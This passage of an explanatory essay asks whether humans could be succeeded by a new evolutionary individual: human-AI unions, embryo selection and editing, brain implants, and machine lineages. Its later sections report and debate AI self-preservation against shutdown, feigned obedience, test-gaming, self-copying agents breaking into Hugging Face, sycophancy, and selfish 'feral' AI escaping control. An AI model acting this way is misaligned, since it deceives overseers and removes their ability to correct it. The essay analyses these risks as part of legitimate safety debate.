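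One exception is the Hutterites, a religious farming people in North America. Their colonies usually divide in two at around 150 members, and the new colony keeps the old one's customs. But families still have their own children, and women usually move to their husband's colony when they marry. The next table compares human societies in general with an animal's body.

| | Animal body | Human society |
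|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the whole | Usually from a single fertilised egg | Rare, by splitting or founding colonies |
| Reproduction of the parts | Only egg and sperm cells can start a new body | Most adults can have children |
| Membership | Nearly always for life | People move, and belong to several groups |
| Specialisation | Mostly permanent | People can usually change jobs |
| Dependence on the whole | Almost complete | Growing |

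In the last row, human societies come closest to resembling a body. The ecologist Yohay Carmel judges societies by their size, their specialisation and how much their members depend on the whole, and he finds six transitions, from the first farming settlements to a possible global network. But his standards leave out whether the society reproduces as a whole, so a modern economy meets them even though it has no offspring.

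Carmel also predicts that societies will increasingly control their members as the transition proceeds. Nejad Kourki responds by citing David Graeber and David Wengrow, who argue that some of the earliest cities, in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine, became large and complex without strong rule from above.

Other biologists had doubts before Waring and Wood published their theory. Szathmáry revised the list of major transitions in 2015 and concluded that human group structure is "too transitory" for a transition in a purely biological sense. Stephen Stearns had suggested in 2007 that humans might have stalled partway through such a transition, because migration blurs the genetic differences between groups and trade makes groups depend on each other.

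### Waring and Wood's reply

Waring and Wood respond that the critics are looking for the wrong kind of group. If inheritance is becoming cultural, the differences that matter between groups are cultural too. An immigrant to France may bring new genes, but their children grow up speaking French. Groups can also overlap and exchange members, as long as the groups affect who survives and reproduces. Fiercer competition between groups might harden their boundaries.

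This is a good answer to Stearns's point about migration, but it doesn't explain how a society would produce offspring. The preprint suggests that the transition will be complete when groups control births through medicine, law and custom, and compares this to when bodies separated their egg and sperm cells from the rest. But a government that controlled every birth would only add citizens to its country, and for the country to reproduce, it would have to create more countries like itself.

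Waring and Wood say falling birth rates are perhaps the strongest evidence that culture is replacing genetic inheritance. Their theory predicts that as culture takes over, passing on skills and ideas will matter more than having children. Worker bees also give up most of their reproduction, but their work helps the hive raise queens and found new hives. When people in rich countries have fewer children, no one else there has more to make up the difference, and their countries don't produce new countries. Lower birth rates may not benefit groups at all, since a preference for small families can spread from woman to woman, as it seems to have done in Italy, whether or not it helps the country.

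Successful societies can also spread by attracting immigrants, or when other countries copy their schools and laws. But copying multiplies the schools and laws rather than the society itself. Dinah Davison and Richard Michod accept something like this and treat groups of traditions as the new individuals. Big-game hunting, for example, needs separate traditions for making tools, killing animals and preparing meat, and each makes sense only alongside the others. Nejad Kourki objects that traditions are more like an organism's traits than like organisms. If he is right, the traditions may evolve together without turning the hunters into parts of a larger organism.

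### Humans and AI as one individual

Rainey also doubts that societies will become organisms. To show what this would require, he imagines a state that assigns everyone to a group and forbids them to leave it or have children outside it. Groups that meet a target split in two and replace those that fail. Selection would then act on groups, but only while someone outside the groups enforced the rules, because individuals would gain by breaking them.

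He thinks a union of humans and AI is much more likely. His model is the complex cell, which began when one microbe came to live inside another. The inner microbe's descendants are the mitochondria, which supply most of the cell's energy and are passed on when it reproduces. Unlike the cells in a mat, the two partners were different organisms that already reproduced. They became one individual when they began to reproduce together.

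Rainey describes an experiment with red and green fluorescent bacteria that shows how selection can keep two partners together. Researchers put equal mixtures of the two, which look yellow, into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 wells closest to yellow and used two samples from each to start 60 new ones. The mixtures survived because selection on the pair overcame the green bacteria's advantage of growing faster. When the researchers chose wells at random instead, green had taken over completely after 35 rounds.

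Humans and their AI devices could be partners of this kind if children inherited their parents' AI. Rainey imagines a law that requires everyone to carry a device and to copy its contents onto a new one for each child. Families would then differ in their AI as well as their genes, and human-AI pairs that left more descendants would pass on both. He worries that governments or religious groups could use such a system to shape behaviour for their own ends.

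Rainey and Hochberg's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) revisits the question now that AI is part of everyday life. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* reports their view that the outcome depends on how societies govern AI. The table compares today's situation with the conditions for humans and AI to form a single evolutionary individual.

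| Condition | Today |
|---|---|
| People's AI differs in ways that affect how many children they have | Partly, since apps can influence health and the choice of a partner |
| Children inherit the AI that their parents' use has shaped | Rarely, though some parents hand down phones and subscriptions |
| AI reproduces only when its users do | No, companies copy it whenever they like |
| Neither partner can survive without the other | Only AI depends on its partner |

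The third condition matters most. A mitochondrion normally reaches the next generation only through an egg, so one that harms its host usually harms its own chances of being passed on. In this respect, AI is more like a germ that spreads from person to person, because a company can sell the same AI to a million people who never have children. Competition between AI products therefore favours those that sell, even if their users leave fewer descendants.

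*Autogenic transitions in individuality* describes three possible routes to a closer union between humans and AI. In the first, AI systems persist and improve without reproducing, and change the conditions in which people live and have children. Today's large language models broadly fit this description, but this route doesn't combine humans and AI into a unit that reproduces as a whole. In the second, AI systems form their own lineages, which then become partners of human lineages. In the third, AI becomes part of how a child develops, and parents pass it on.

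Rainey wrote in 2023 that such a union could happen soon. A law could make human–AI pairs units of selection within a generation, but selection would need many more generations to adapt them to each other. The 35 rounds of the bacterial experiment took 70 days. At 29 years per human generation, 35 rounds would take about 1,000 years, and few societies would agree to discard half of their families in each round. Rainey points out that AI, unlike a hammer, can learn from its user and respond at once, so people could come to depend on it much sooner. But dependence alone doesn't make two things one individual, as most people's dependence on electricity shows.

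### Why humans inside a larger whole would have a successor

Humans would survive inside a society or a human–AI pair that had become an individual, just as cells survive inside animals. That individual would still be a successor, because it would replace people as the unit that reproduces and adapts. Selection would favour whatever helped the whole leave more offspring, even if it harmed the members. A honeybee that stings a bear to defend the hive usually dies, but her sting can help the colony survive and produce new colonies.

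The members of such a group could also lose the ability to live alone. Mitochondria have lost most of the genes their free-living ancestors had and can no longer survive outside a cell. Humans who had not joined the new organism might continue to live alongside it, as free-living bacteria still live alongside animals and plants.

Such a successor wouldn't have to be more intelligent than humans, or even have a mind. An oak tree, for example, is an evolutionary individual but doesn't think. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what further organisation a human–AI individual would need to also count as a single thinker. A group could begin to reproduce as a whole without ever waking up in the way Vinge imagined a computer network might.

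## Could humans alter themselves into a new species?

Biologists usually define a species as a group whose members can have fertile offspring with each other but not with outsiders. For a new species to form, something must stop two populations from interbreeding, a condition called reproductive isolation. Some barriers act before fertilisation, as when two kinds of frog breed in different months. Others act later, as when a horse and a donkey produce a mule, which is almost always sterile.

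Isolation often begins when a barrier such as a sea or mountain range divides a population. The two halves then change separately until they can no longer interbreed. In humans this would be very slow. The ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated more than half a million years ago, but the two groups still had children together when they met.

Migration works against isolation because it carries genes from one population to another. In a simple model by the geneticist Sewall Wright, the share of genetic variation that lies between populations settles at about

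1 / (1 + 4M),

where M is the number of migrants who arrive in each population per generation and have children there. With one migrant per generation, the share is 20 percent, and with a thousand it is about 0.025 percent. The size of the populations makes no difference, because chance changes large populations more slowly. The formula covers only variants that selection ignores, and strong selection can keep populations different despite migration. But about 300 million people now live outside the country where they were born, so humans are in a poor position to split.

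A species can also change without splitting. If everyone's descendants change together, they may eventually differ so much from their ancestors that a biologist would classify them as a new species, though no child ever belonged to a different species from its parents. Huxley's transhumanism fits this pattern. A split would leave two kinds of human living side by side, as in Hawking's prediction that unimproved humans would be unable to compete.

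In *Remaking Eden* (1997), the biologist Lee Silver imagined humans splitting into two species, as the genetically enhanced rich marry only each other until they can no longer have children with anyone else. They would have to avoid having children with outsiders for a very long time, because those children would carry the new genes into the rest of the population. Engineers could try to create a barrier by rearranging chromosomes, but parents would have to want a child who could have children with almost nobody. Even then, the barrier might not work. Domestic horses have 64 chromosomes and Przewalski's horses have 66, yet their hybrid foals are fertile.

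### Choosing embryos

The mildest way to alter descendants is to choose among embryos a couple could have conceived anyway. In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body. A laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo, read their DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants on a trait. Doctors then implant the embryo whose score the parents prefer.

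Most estimates of what this could achieve concern intelligence-test scores. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, expected the effects over the next 50 years to be significant but probably not drastic. The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reproduces their main result, that choosing the best of ten embryos would raise a child's IQ by 11.5 points on average. The calculation is

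gain = k × s.

Here s is the standard deviation of the embryos' predicted IQs, which Shulman and Bostrom set at 7.5 points, and k is how many standard deviations the best embryo is above the average one. The value of k is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Multiplying by s gives gains of 4.2, 11.5 and 18.8 points, so going from ten embryos to a hundred adds only about 7 points.

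The value of s was optimistic. Siblings share half of the genetic variation in a population, so a spread of 7.5 points among embryos requires a score that accounts for about half of all differences in IQ. Later studies of siblings put the limit much lower. According to *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, even an ideal score of the present type could account for only 14 percent, which reduces s to about 4 points and the gain from ten embryos to about 6. The scores in *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families* (Okbay, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a study of three million people, account for only 4.9 percent of differences in IQ, which gives a gain of 3.6 points by the same calculation.

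Part of the problem is that polygenic scores predict differences between siblings less accurately than differences between strangers. *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* reports that scores predicted IQ 48 percent less well within families than between them, but height only about 12 percent less well. Between families, a polygenic score for IQ can also reflect differences in upbringing and wealth that correlate with certain genetic variants. Embryos from the same couple don't differ in these ways, so that part of the score doesn't help in choosing among them.

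Real clinics also rarely have ten healthy embryos to choose from, and the best one may fail to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* accounted for such losses in two groups of actual patients and estimated average gains of 0.39 and 0.68 points, using the scores available in 2016. Better scores would raise these gains, but the number of embryos would still limit them.

Companies already sell this kind of embryo selection. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* describes embryo testing in the United States as largely unregulated. At the time, the company Genomic Prediction tested embryos for very low predicted IQ but did not screen for high IQ. A newer company, Herasight, includes intelligence in its testing. In *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Herasight's representative Jonathan Anomaly says that most parents don't simply pick the embryo with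 the highest predicted IQ, since they also have to weigh the risks of disease.

### Three rounds in a lifetime

Suppose every couple in the world chose the best of ten embryos, and their children did the same. The table shows how long it would take to raise the average IQ by 60 points, to a level that about one person in 30,000 reaches today. It assumes generations of 25 to 30 years and the same gain in each.

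| Estimate | Gain per generation | Generations needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | 11.5 points | 6 | 150–180 |
| Ceiling from sibling studies | 6 points | 10 | 250–300 |
| Scores from 2022 | 3.6 points | 17 | 425–510 |

A gain of 6 points in a generation is very fast for biology. It equals 0.4 standard deviations, or 0.4 haldanes, compared with 0.25 in the earlier example of finches' beaks. It is also far faster than the natural selection that geneticists have found in ancient DNA. But an 80-year lifetime allows only about three rounds of selection, which would add about 18 points. Someone born in 2026 from a selected embryo would choose embryos for the next round in the 2050s.

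The table's estimates are also optimistic. According to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, probably no more than about 10 percent of Americans would ever use IVF. At that rate, a 6-point gain for the children conceived this way would raise the national average by 0.6 points. The gains also might not add up over generations. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts* describes a study of British volunteers in which variants that seemed to raise carriers' ability were associated with lower ability in their children, apart from anything the children inherited. If this effect is real, one generation's gain could partly disappear in the next. According to the post, however, it is more likely that researchers don't yet understand what the scores measure.

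Even after all 60 points, the changed population would not be a separate species, because its members could still have children with anyone whose ancestors had never used IVF.

### Editing embryos

Selection can only use variants the parents already carry. Germ-line editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so the person who develops from it can pass the change on. The usual tool is CRISPR, in which a short piece of RNA guides an enzyme to cut a matching stretch of DNA. When the cell repairs the cut, the sequence changes. The enzyme sometimes cuts in the wrong place, and in an embryo that has begun to divide, the edit may reach only some of the cells.

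The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos in 2018. He had tried to protect twin girls from HIV by disabling a gene called CCR5. A Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years. He wanted to imitate a variant that many Europeans inherit naturally, so even a perfect edit would not have given the twins anything new to the species.

NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes two American companies working towards starting pregnancies with edited embryos, which remains illegal in the United States. Origin Genomics, in New York, takes stem cells from donated embryos and tests which editing tools can safely correct mutations that cause disease. It said at its launch that it was "solely focused on research". Preventive, in San Francisco, has raised $30 million from backers including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam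 Altman, according to Bibaleze.si's *Otroci po naročilu*. Preventive's founder says it has no present plans to implant edited embryos and will publish its safety results first.

Some supporters have larger ambitions. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports on a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, California, where participants discussed making children smarter and stronger as well as healthier. The physicist Stephen Hsu, who co-founded Genomic Prediction, told them that future historians would highlight the meeting when they studied how humans "seized control of their own evolution". The work under way is much more modest, since replacing a mutation that causes Huntington's disease with the ordinary sequence makes a child genetically more like other people.

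Gene editing is poorly suited to traits that depend on thousands of variants. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* assumes that an embryo could safely take about five edits, each worth about 0.2 IQ points. But the variants in a genetic score often lie near the ones that affect the trait without affecting it themselves, so editing them does nothing. If one edit in ten hits the right variant, five edits would add an average of 0.1 points. Gaining 60 points would take 300 correct edits, or 3,000 attempts. In 2019 researchers made about 2,600 edits in a single cell, but these were in repeated sequences, where one guide RNA can target thousands of sites.

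Without those limits, editing could make a large change in one generation instead of ten, but it would still take a generation to find out whether the change was safe. The twins whose embryos He Jiankui edited are about eight years old, so nobody can yet know whether the edits will affect them as adults or affect their children.

### Selection in cultured cells

Repeated selection in a laboratory would avoid most of the wait between generations. Shulman described the idea, now called iterated embryo selection, in 2009. Scientists would choose the embryos with the best scores, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos. They would choose again from the new embryos, without anyone being born in between. Shulman and Bostrom assumed each round would take six months or less. Ten rounds at 6 points each would take at most five years, instead of 250 to 300.

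The method is not currently possible in humans. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* identifies making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells as the main obstacle. Biologists have bred live mice from eggs grown this way, but no one has reported a human birth from eggs or sperm made this way, and iterated selection would need the process to work many times in a row.

Another drawback, which Shulman and Bostrom pointed out, is that laboratories would need many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them. That might put many parents off. On the other hand, a laboratory could spread the cost of the early rounds over many children.

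Another problem is that no one grows up during the process. Animal breeders measure each generation before they breed the next, so they notice when a cow that gives more milk also goes lame. Scientists working with cultured cells would have only the score. Each round also reshuffles the DNA, which separates the variants in the score from the nearby variants that affect the trait. After ten rounds the embryos would have extremely high scores, but scientists would have no evidence of what those scores meant until they could study the children.

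If a laboratory mastered the method in 2035, it could finish ten rounds by 2040, and the first children would be adults by about 2060, within the lifetime of many people alive today. But these adults would be a small group of unusual people, not yet a successor to humanity. The median age in the world is about 31, so even if every baby were altered from tomorrow, altered people would not be a majority for roughly three decades.

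### Brain implants

Embryo selection can't change an adult's genes, but adults can have surgery to implant devices that connect the brain to a computer. Several companies make these implants, and the best known is Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016. Its surgical robot inserts flexible threads carrying electrodes into the brain. The electrodes record the activity of nerve cells when a person tries to move, and software turns the signals into commands for a cursor or a robotic arm.

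Neuralink implanted its first device in a patient in January 2024. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which collects the company's own announcements, counts 21 participants by January 2026 and trials in the United States, Canada, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. In November 2026 the company said it had implanted devices in more than 30 people and had permission from the US Food and Drug Administration for a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman explains in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that this permission is not approval of the implant, which does not cure paralysis or restore movement.

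Vance's *The Merge* describes Musk's belief that humans and machines will become one, which resembles Vinge's route to superhuman intelligence through close links with computers. The results so far from Neuralink's brain implants are remarkable for people who can't move their hands, but they are not superhuman. By Neuralink's figures, several participants have matched the 8 to 10 bits a second that an able-bodied person transmits with a mouse. By imagining finger movements, some have typed up to 40 words a minute, about the speed of an ordinary typist. The implant gives them a new way to send commands to a computer, but these figures are not evidence that it makes them think better.

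Children don't inherit their parents' implants, just as they don't inherit the effects of a drug that improves concentration, so each generation has to acquire them again. Implants can be introduced much faster than genetic changes, because adults can get them and engineers can improve the design every year. But the change is also easy to lose, like anything else that depends on tradition.

None of these routes is likely to produce a successor within one generation. The inherited changes now available are small, and the large ones depend on methods that nobody has made work in humans. Implants can spread faster but don't change what children inherit. Healy expected AI and biology to join in a neo-human, and scientists have begun to combine the two in the laboratory. Origin Genomics is testing gene editors that its scientists designed with the help of AI. Such tools may shorten the search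 for a safe edit, but an edited child would still take about 18 years to grow up.

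## Could machines become a lineage that replaces humans?

A company can copy a finished AI system onto thousands of computers in a day, while a child takes years to grow up. A lineage of machines could therefore change much faster than humanity. In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler suggested that such a lineage already existed and would eventually rule the earth.

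Butler made the suggestion while farming sheep in New Zealand, before he wrote the novels that made him famous. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution, he made it in a letter to a Christchurch newspaper, *Darwin Among the Machines*, under the pseudonym Cellarius. He treated the lever as the ancestor of all machinery and argued that machines had advanced far faster than animals and plants. He concluded that people were creating their own successors and would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He thought this might be comfortable, since owners feed and look after their animals, but he still ended by urging people to destroy every machine.

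Butler also noticed that machines depended on people to reproduce. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), an imaginary author argues that this hardly matters. Red clover can't reproduce unless bumblebees carry its pollen, yet nobody says that clover has no reproductive system. People might play the same role for machines. But people, unlike bees, can agree to stop, and the people of Erewhon have banned every machine invented in the previous 271 years.

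### Genetic takeover

Clover still needs bees, so Butler's example doesn't explain how machines could replace the people they depend on. In the 1980s, the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith described a possible way in a theory about how life began. He proposed that the first things to evolve were clay crystals. A growing crystal repeats its pattern of defects, and when it breaks, each piece keeps the pattern. Patterns that helped the clay spread would have become more common. Some clays might then have produced organic molecules that helped the clay survive. Eventually one kind of molecule would have carried hereditary information better than clay did, and its descendants would no longer have needed the clay. Cairns-Smith called this a genetic takeover.

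The evidence for clay life is poor. In 2007 chemists tested the idea by breaking crystals of another substance and growing new ones from the pieces. The new crystals inherited the old defects but gained so many others that selection would have had little effect. But many biologists think a different takeover happened early in life's history, when DNA replaced the related molecule RNA as the main store of hereditary information.

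Hans Moravec applied Cairns-Smith's idea to humanity in *Mind Children* (1988). Genes built the human brain, and brains produced culture, which still needs people to carry it on. Moravec argued that once machines could maintain and improve themselves, culture could continue without people, as organic molecules had continued without clay. He expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years. Humans would live off the robots' work for a while and then fade away.

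But a genetic takeover doesn't have to displace the existing lineage. When DNA replaced RNA, the cells that used RNA presumably left descendants that stored their information in DNA. The closest human equivalent would be people who moved their minds into machines, which Moravec also expected, and they would be altered descendants of humans. A separate lineage of robots would be more like one species driving out another, so the history of DNA is not a precedent for it.

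### Blackmore and Sutton

Susan Blackmore, who wrote *The Meme Machine*, proposed in 2008 that a third replicator was appearing, after genes and memes. She called it "temes", digital information that machines copy, vary and select without people. She warned that each new replicator is dangerous to whatever carries it. In her account, memes had made human brains large and a burden on the body, and temes could lead people to use up the planet's resources building ever more computers.

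Her idea depends on machines doing all three steps: copying, varying and selecting. A phone that backs up a photograph copies it but doesn't vary it or select among versions. Video sites come closer, since AI can now generate videos and an algorithm selects which ones to show. But the algorithm relies mostly on what people watch, so people still do much of the selecting.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn by trial and error, doesn't think machines need to be replicators to succeed humanity. In a 2025 interview, he gave four reasons to expect AI to take over: no authority speaks for all of humanity, researchers will discover how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will eventually gain the most resources and power.

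The last step is the weakest. Intelligence helps people gain power, but the most powerful people are rarely the most intelligent, because power also comes from armies, property and votes. A very intelligent machine that owns nothing and does only what its users ask has no power of its own.

Sutton describes the change as one from replication to design. People can have children without understanding how a body works, whereas engineers can in principle understand an AI and change any part of it. If he is right, a machine successor would break with the process that produced humans, so the intervals between earlier stages of that process would not help predict when the successor will arrive.

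### Family trees of AI models

An AI model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Developers often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. The new model starts with a copy of the old one's weights, and the further training changes some of them. Lewontin's conditions seem easy to meet, since models differ, developers copy some far more often than others, and the copies resemble the originals.

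*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. One family, descended from an IBM language model, has 147 members in five generations. The IBM model has 18 direct offspring, only two of which have offspring of their own. Some lineages on the site run to nearly 40 generations.

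Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance between models by comparing the labels and descriptions that accompany each one, such as its licence and the languages it handles. Models in the same family were much more alike than models picked at random. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were usually more like each other than like the parent, which random mutation would not produce. Suppose a parent has 20 labels, and three change at random in each of its two offspring. Each offspring then differs from the parent in three labels, and the two usually differ from each other in about six. If the same three labels change in the same way in both, the offspring still differ from the parent in three but are identical to each other.

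The changes therefore had a direction, as the table shows.

| Trait | Change from parent to offspring | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | differs in 15% of cases | from restrictive or commercial to permissive |
| Task | differs in 23% of cases | from general processing to more specialised uses |
| Languages | offspring list fewer | towards English only |
| Documentation | about half as long | towards automatically generated text |

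The researchers did not expect the drift in licences, because some new licences may break the terms of the old ones. They suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action.

These results are weak evidence of how the models themselves evolve, because a developer can change a licence on a web page without changing the model's weights. Someone may list only English for a fine-tuned model because they never tested it in other languages. Software that fills in descriptions automatically could also make sibling models look alike.

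The study also measures change during transmission rather than selection, because it didn't test whether a model's traits affect how many offspring it has. It shows that models have ancestors and that developers change them in consistent directions, much as earlier evidence showed for cornets and computer programs.

### Chips, power and factories

A model that copied itself would still need a computer to run on. The most advanced chips come from a handful of factories, all of which use a type of printing machine that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The factories need pure chemicals and steady electricity, and the data centres that use the chips need cooling and repairs. People do or supervise most of this work. Robots may take over more of it, but no group of robots can yet build a chip factory, let alone the mines and power stations that supply it.

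Machines might gain resources and control without taking them from people by force. Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, observes that AI companies already raise money, buy chips, secure energy and protect their models from theft. Theorists had expected an AI to pursue such things for itself, as steps towards some final goal. But according to Estep, today's language models have no final goal and only act on their users' goals. He thinks AI's owners could gradually hand it control of important decisions without intending to, by pursuing resources and improvements on its behalf.

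Gradually handing decisions to machines is a more believable route to replacement than a robot uprising, because each step can be profitable for the people who take it. It also doesn't require machines to evolve by natural selection. Estep thinks the usual conditions for selection, such as large populations that reproduce and die, are largely missing from AI. But handing over decisions isn't enough to create a successor, because people may be able to take them back. A bank that lets software approve its loans can go back to employing loan officers, at least while some people still know how to do the job. The handover would be permanent only if nobody could reverse it, or if the risk of falling behind competitors kept everyone from trying.

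### Does competition favour selfish AI?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks competition will have this effect. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that companies and governments will give AI more and more freedom because those that don't will lose to rivals that do. He expects the most effective systems to spread, and he expects them to be deceptive, seek power and have weak moral constraints.

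Hendrycks bases this expectation on how cooperation evolves. Animals mostly help relatives, which share their genes, or partners that are likely to return the favour. He thinks neither kind of cooperation would protect humans, because AI systems are not related to humans, and humans would have little to offer a system that was better than them at everything.

An AI can be selfish in his sense without having selfish motives. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, applies the word to any trait that expands AI's influence at humans' expense. One of its examples is an AI that helps engineers build a more intelligent system that happens to be harder to understand, so they lose some control over it even though they may be delighted with the result.

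In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but point out that domestic animals meet them too. Yet many breeds of dog are gentle and obedient, because people rarely breed from a dog that bites its owner. Blind natural selection tends to favour animals that put their own survival and reproduction first, but breeders can favour animals that don't. So far, people likewise decide which AI systems to develop, release and discard.

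Spaniels have floppy ears because breeders like them. One could also say that a spaniel's genes selfishly manipulate people into making more spaniels by giving them floppy ears. Boudry and Friederich grant that this isn't strictly wrong, but it explains nothing, and it doesn't mean that spaniels are trying to replace their owners. The same applies to an AI that spreads because its customers find it useful.

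They answer the point about competition with the history of aviation. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and governments set strict rules. Pan Am went bankrupt after the 1988 bombing of one of its planes over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures and led to costly settlements. Nuclear power has also become safer.

Aviation is an encouraging example, but it is a favourable case because passengers and crew are the first to suffer in a crash, so both customers and airlines want safety. An AI that helps one company beat its rivals may do most of its harm to people who never bought it and so can't put pressure on the company by refusing to buy. Safety would then depend almost entirely on rules. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that regulation may be harder with AI, because it has so many uses and even its designers don't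 fully understand how it works. They argue that such problems could make AI dangerous but would not by themselves favour selfishness.

### When domestication would fail

Boudry and Friederich define domestication as human control over reproduction, so an animal goes feral when it escapes and chooses its own mates. An AI would go feral if it copied itself without supervision. The two philosophers agree with Hendrycks that if the copies also varied and competed for computers and money over many generations, selection could favour those that resisted being switched off.

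They describe several ways this could begin. Someone might release such a system by mistake, or a government might deliberately breed robots by making them fight. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagined a walled jungle in which millions of robots battle for control of a factory, and the winners use it to make more robots like themselves. A third danger is an AI that understands how people choose among systems and pretends to be obedient. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would already have to be selfish to want to do this, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. Selection could still produce selfishness gradually if each generation were slightly more selfish than the last and the designers never noticed.

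Domestication also does not guarantee safety. An army could breed an AI to kill efficiently while keeping full control of its reproduction, and that AI would be domesticated in the same sense as an aggressive guard dog.

Even feral machines might not evolve blindly. Boudry and Friederich think that very intelligent systems would plan their own development instead of leaving it to natural selection. That would be true of a single system that controlled all the others. But if thousands of systems each planned for themselves, new variants would come from planning, and the systems whose plans gained them the most computers would still become more common.

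Self-preservation could also arise without selection. An AI with almost any goal might stop people from switching it off, because it could not reach the goal once it was off. Boudry says in the Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that this argument depends on disputed assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected. Researchers have reported systems that seem to protect themselves in tests, but Estep thinks these systems are imitating behaviour learned from human writing. Such imitation could still be dangerous, but it would not be evidence that machines had evolved an interest in survival.

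### Evolvable AI

Evolutionary biologists joined the dispute in 2026, when Szathmáry, who helped define the major transitions, published a warning with the biologist Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels. Their abstract, in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, cites programs that search for better models by variation and selection, and systems that rewrite their own learning rules. The three think AI that can evolve could bring about another major transition, and they propose controls on its replication.

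They distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people choose which systems reproduce, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which systems reproduce and compete on their own. In an ecosystem, AI could evolve faster than animals. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares how systems could borrow code to how bacteria borrow genes. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute in Hungary, adds that AI could also inherit what earlier systems had learned. AI would not have to be cleverer than people to do harm in this way, since viruses do harm without any intelligence.

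Boudry replied that AI is still fully domesticated. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour and may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Suppose a system fails this way once in 100,000 tasks. Ten thousand tests would have about a 90 percent chance of missing the problem, but at a million tasks a day the system would fail about ten times a day.

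Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always worked this way. People bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. But this history is less reassuring than he suggests. His paper with Friederich mentions that potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous varieties by accident. A flaw in a popular AI could harm more people than a bad potato, because it would appear in every copy at once.

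Boudry also argues that an AI can't truly deceive anyone, because it has no stake in the outcome. A moth whose markings fool birds has more descendants, but by this argument, a chatbot's future copies don't depend on whether it fools its users. This isn't quite right, because deception could affect which models get copied, even under domestication. If developers test ten versions of a model and release the one that scores best, a version that scores well by misleading the testers gets copied more. For deception to accumulate as it does in moths, later models would also have to inherit it, and nobody has shown that this is happening.

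Müller and his colleagues add that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests without anyone explicitly asking them to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR found that about 700 of them took part, apparently to find out how the test was scored. The attack showed that agents can escape their makers' control, but to go feral, these agents would then have had to keep making varied copies of themselves that nobody chose or stopped.

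The two sides are closer on policy. Boudry supports a ban on releasing AI agents that replicate themselves. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators would first need a reliable way to tell when a system has become able to evolve. Boudry is somewhat reassured that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts, but one fungus has probably driven about 90 amphibian species to extinction, partly because it can survive in other species that tolerate it.

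### Truth, loyalty and justice

Healy hoped that the new evolution would favour truth, loyalty, justice and freedom. If people keep choosing which machines to copy, the result depends on which qualities they reward, and these four don't always occur together.

People reward truth when they can check it. A programmer soon stops using an AI whose code doesn't run. When users can't or don't want to check an answer, they may reward whatever pleases them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said one cause was training that relied too much on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

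Loyalty is easier to breed, as dogs show, but a loyal machine serves even an unjust owner. A dictator would especially want loyal machines, since soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Justice and freedom would spread only if the people doing the choosing wanted them for others as well as themselves.

If machines reproduced on their own, they might still cooperate, because helping a partner can benefit both. This could produce something like the "mutually supportive" group that Healy described. But machines would gain most by cooperating with partners that had something to offer, and Healy's argument includes no reason to think humans would be among them.

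### Bostrom on competition without enjoyment

In *The future of human evolution*, Bostrom (2004) examined what would happen if competition continued without limits. He asked whether evolution must lead to forms of life that are more valuable as well as more complex, and described two ways it might not.

In one scenario, people or digital minds hand over one mental task after another to specialised programs that do it better. Eventually the programs do everything, and an extremely complex economy runs with nobody conscious left in it. In another, conscious minds survive but do nothing except work. Humans value music, jokes, sport, friendship and play, all of which take time and energy. These activities may have helped our ancestors survive or attract partners, but they might be useless to a digital mind that reproduces by copying itself.

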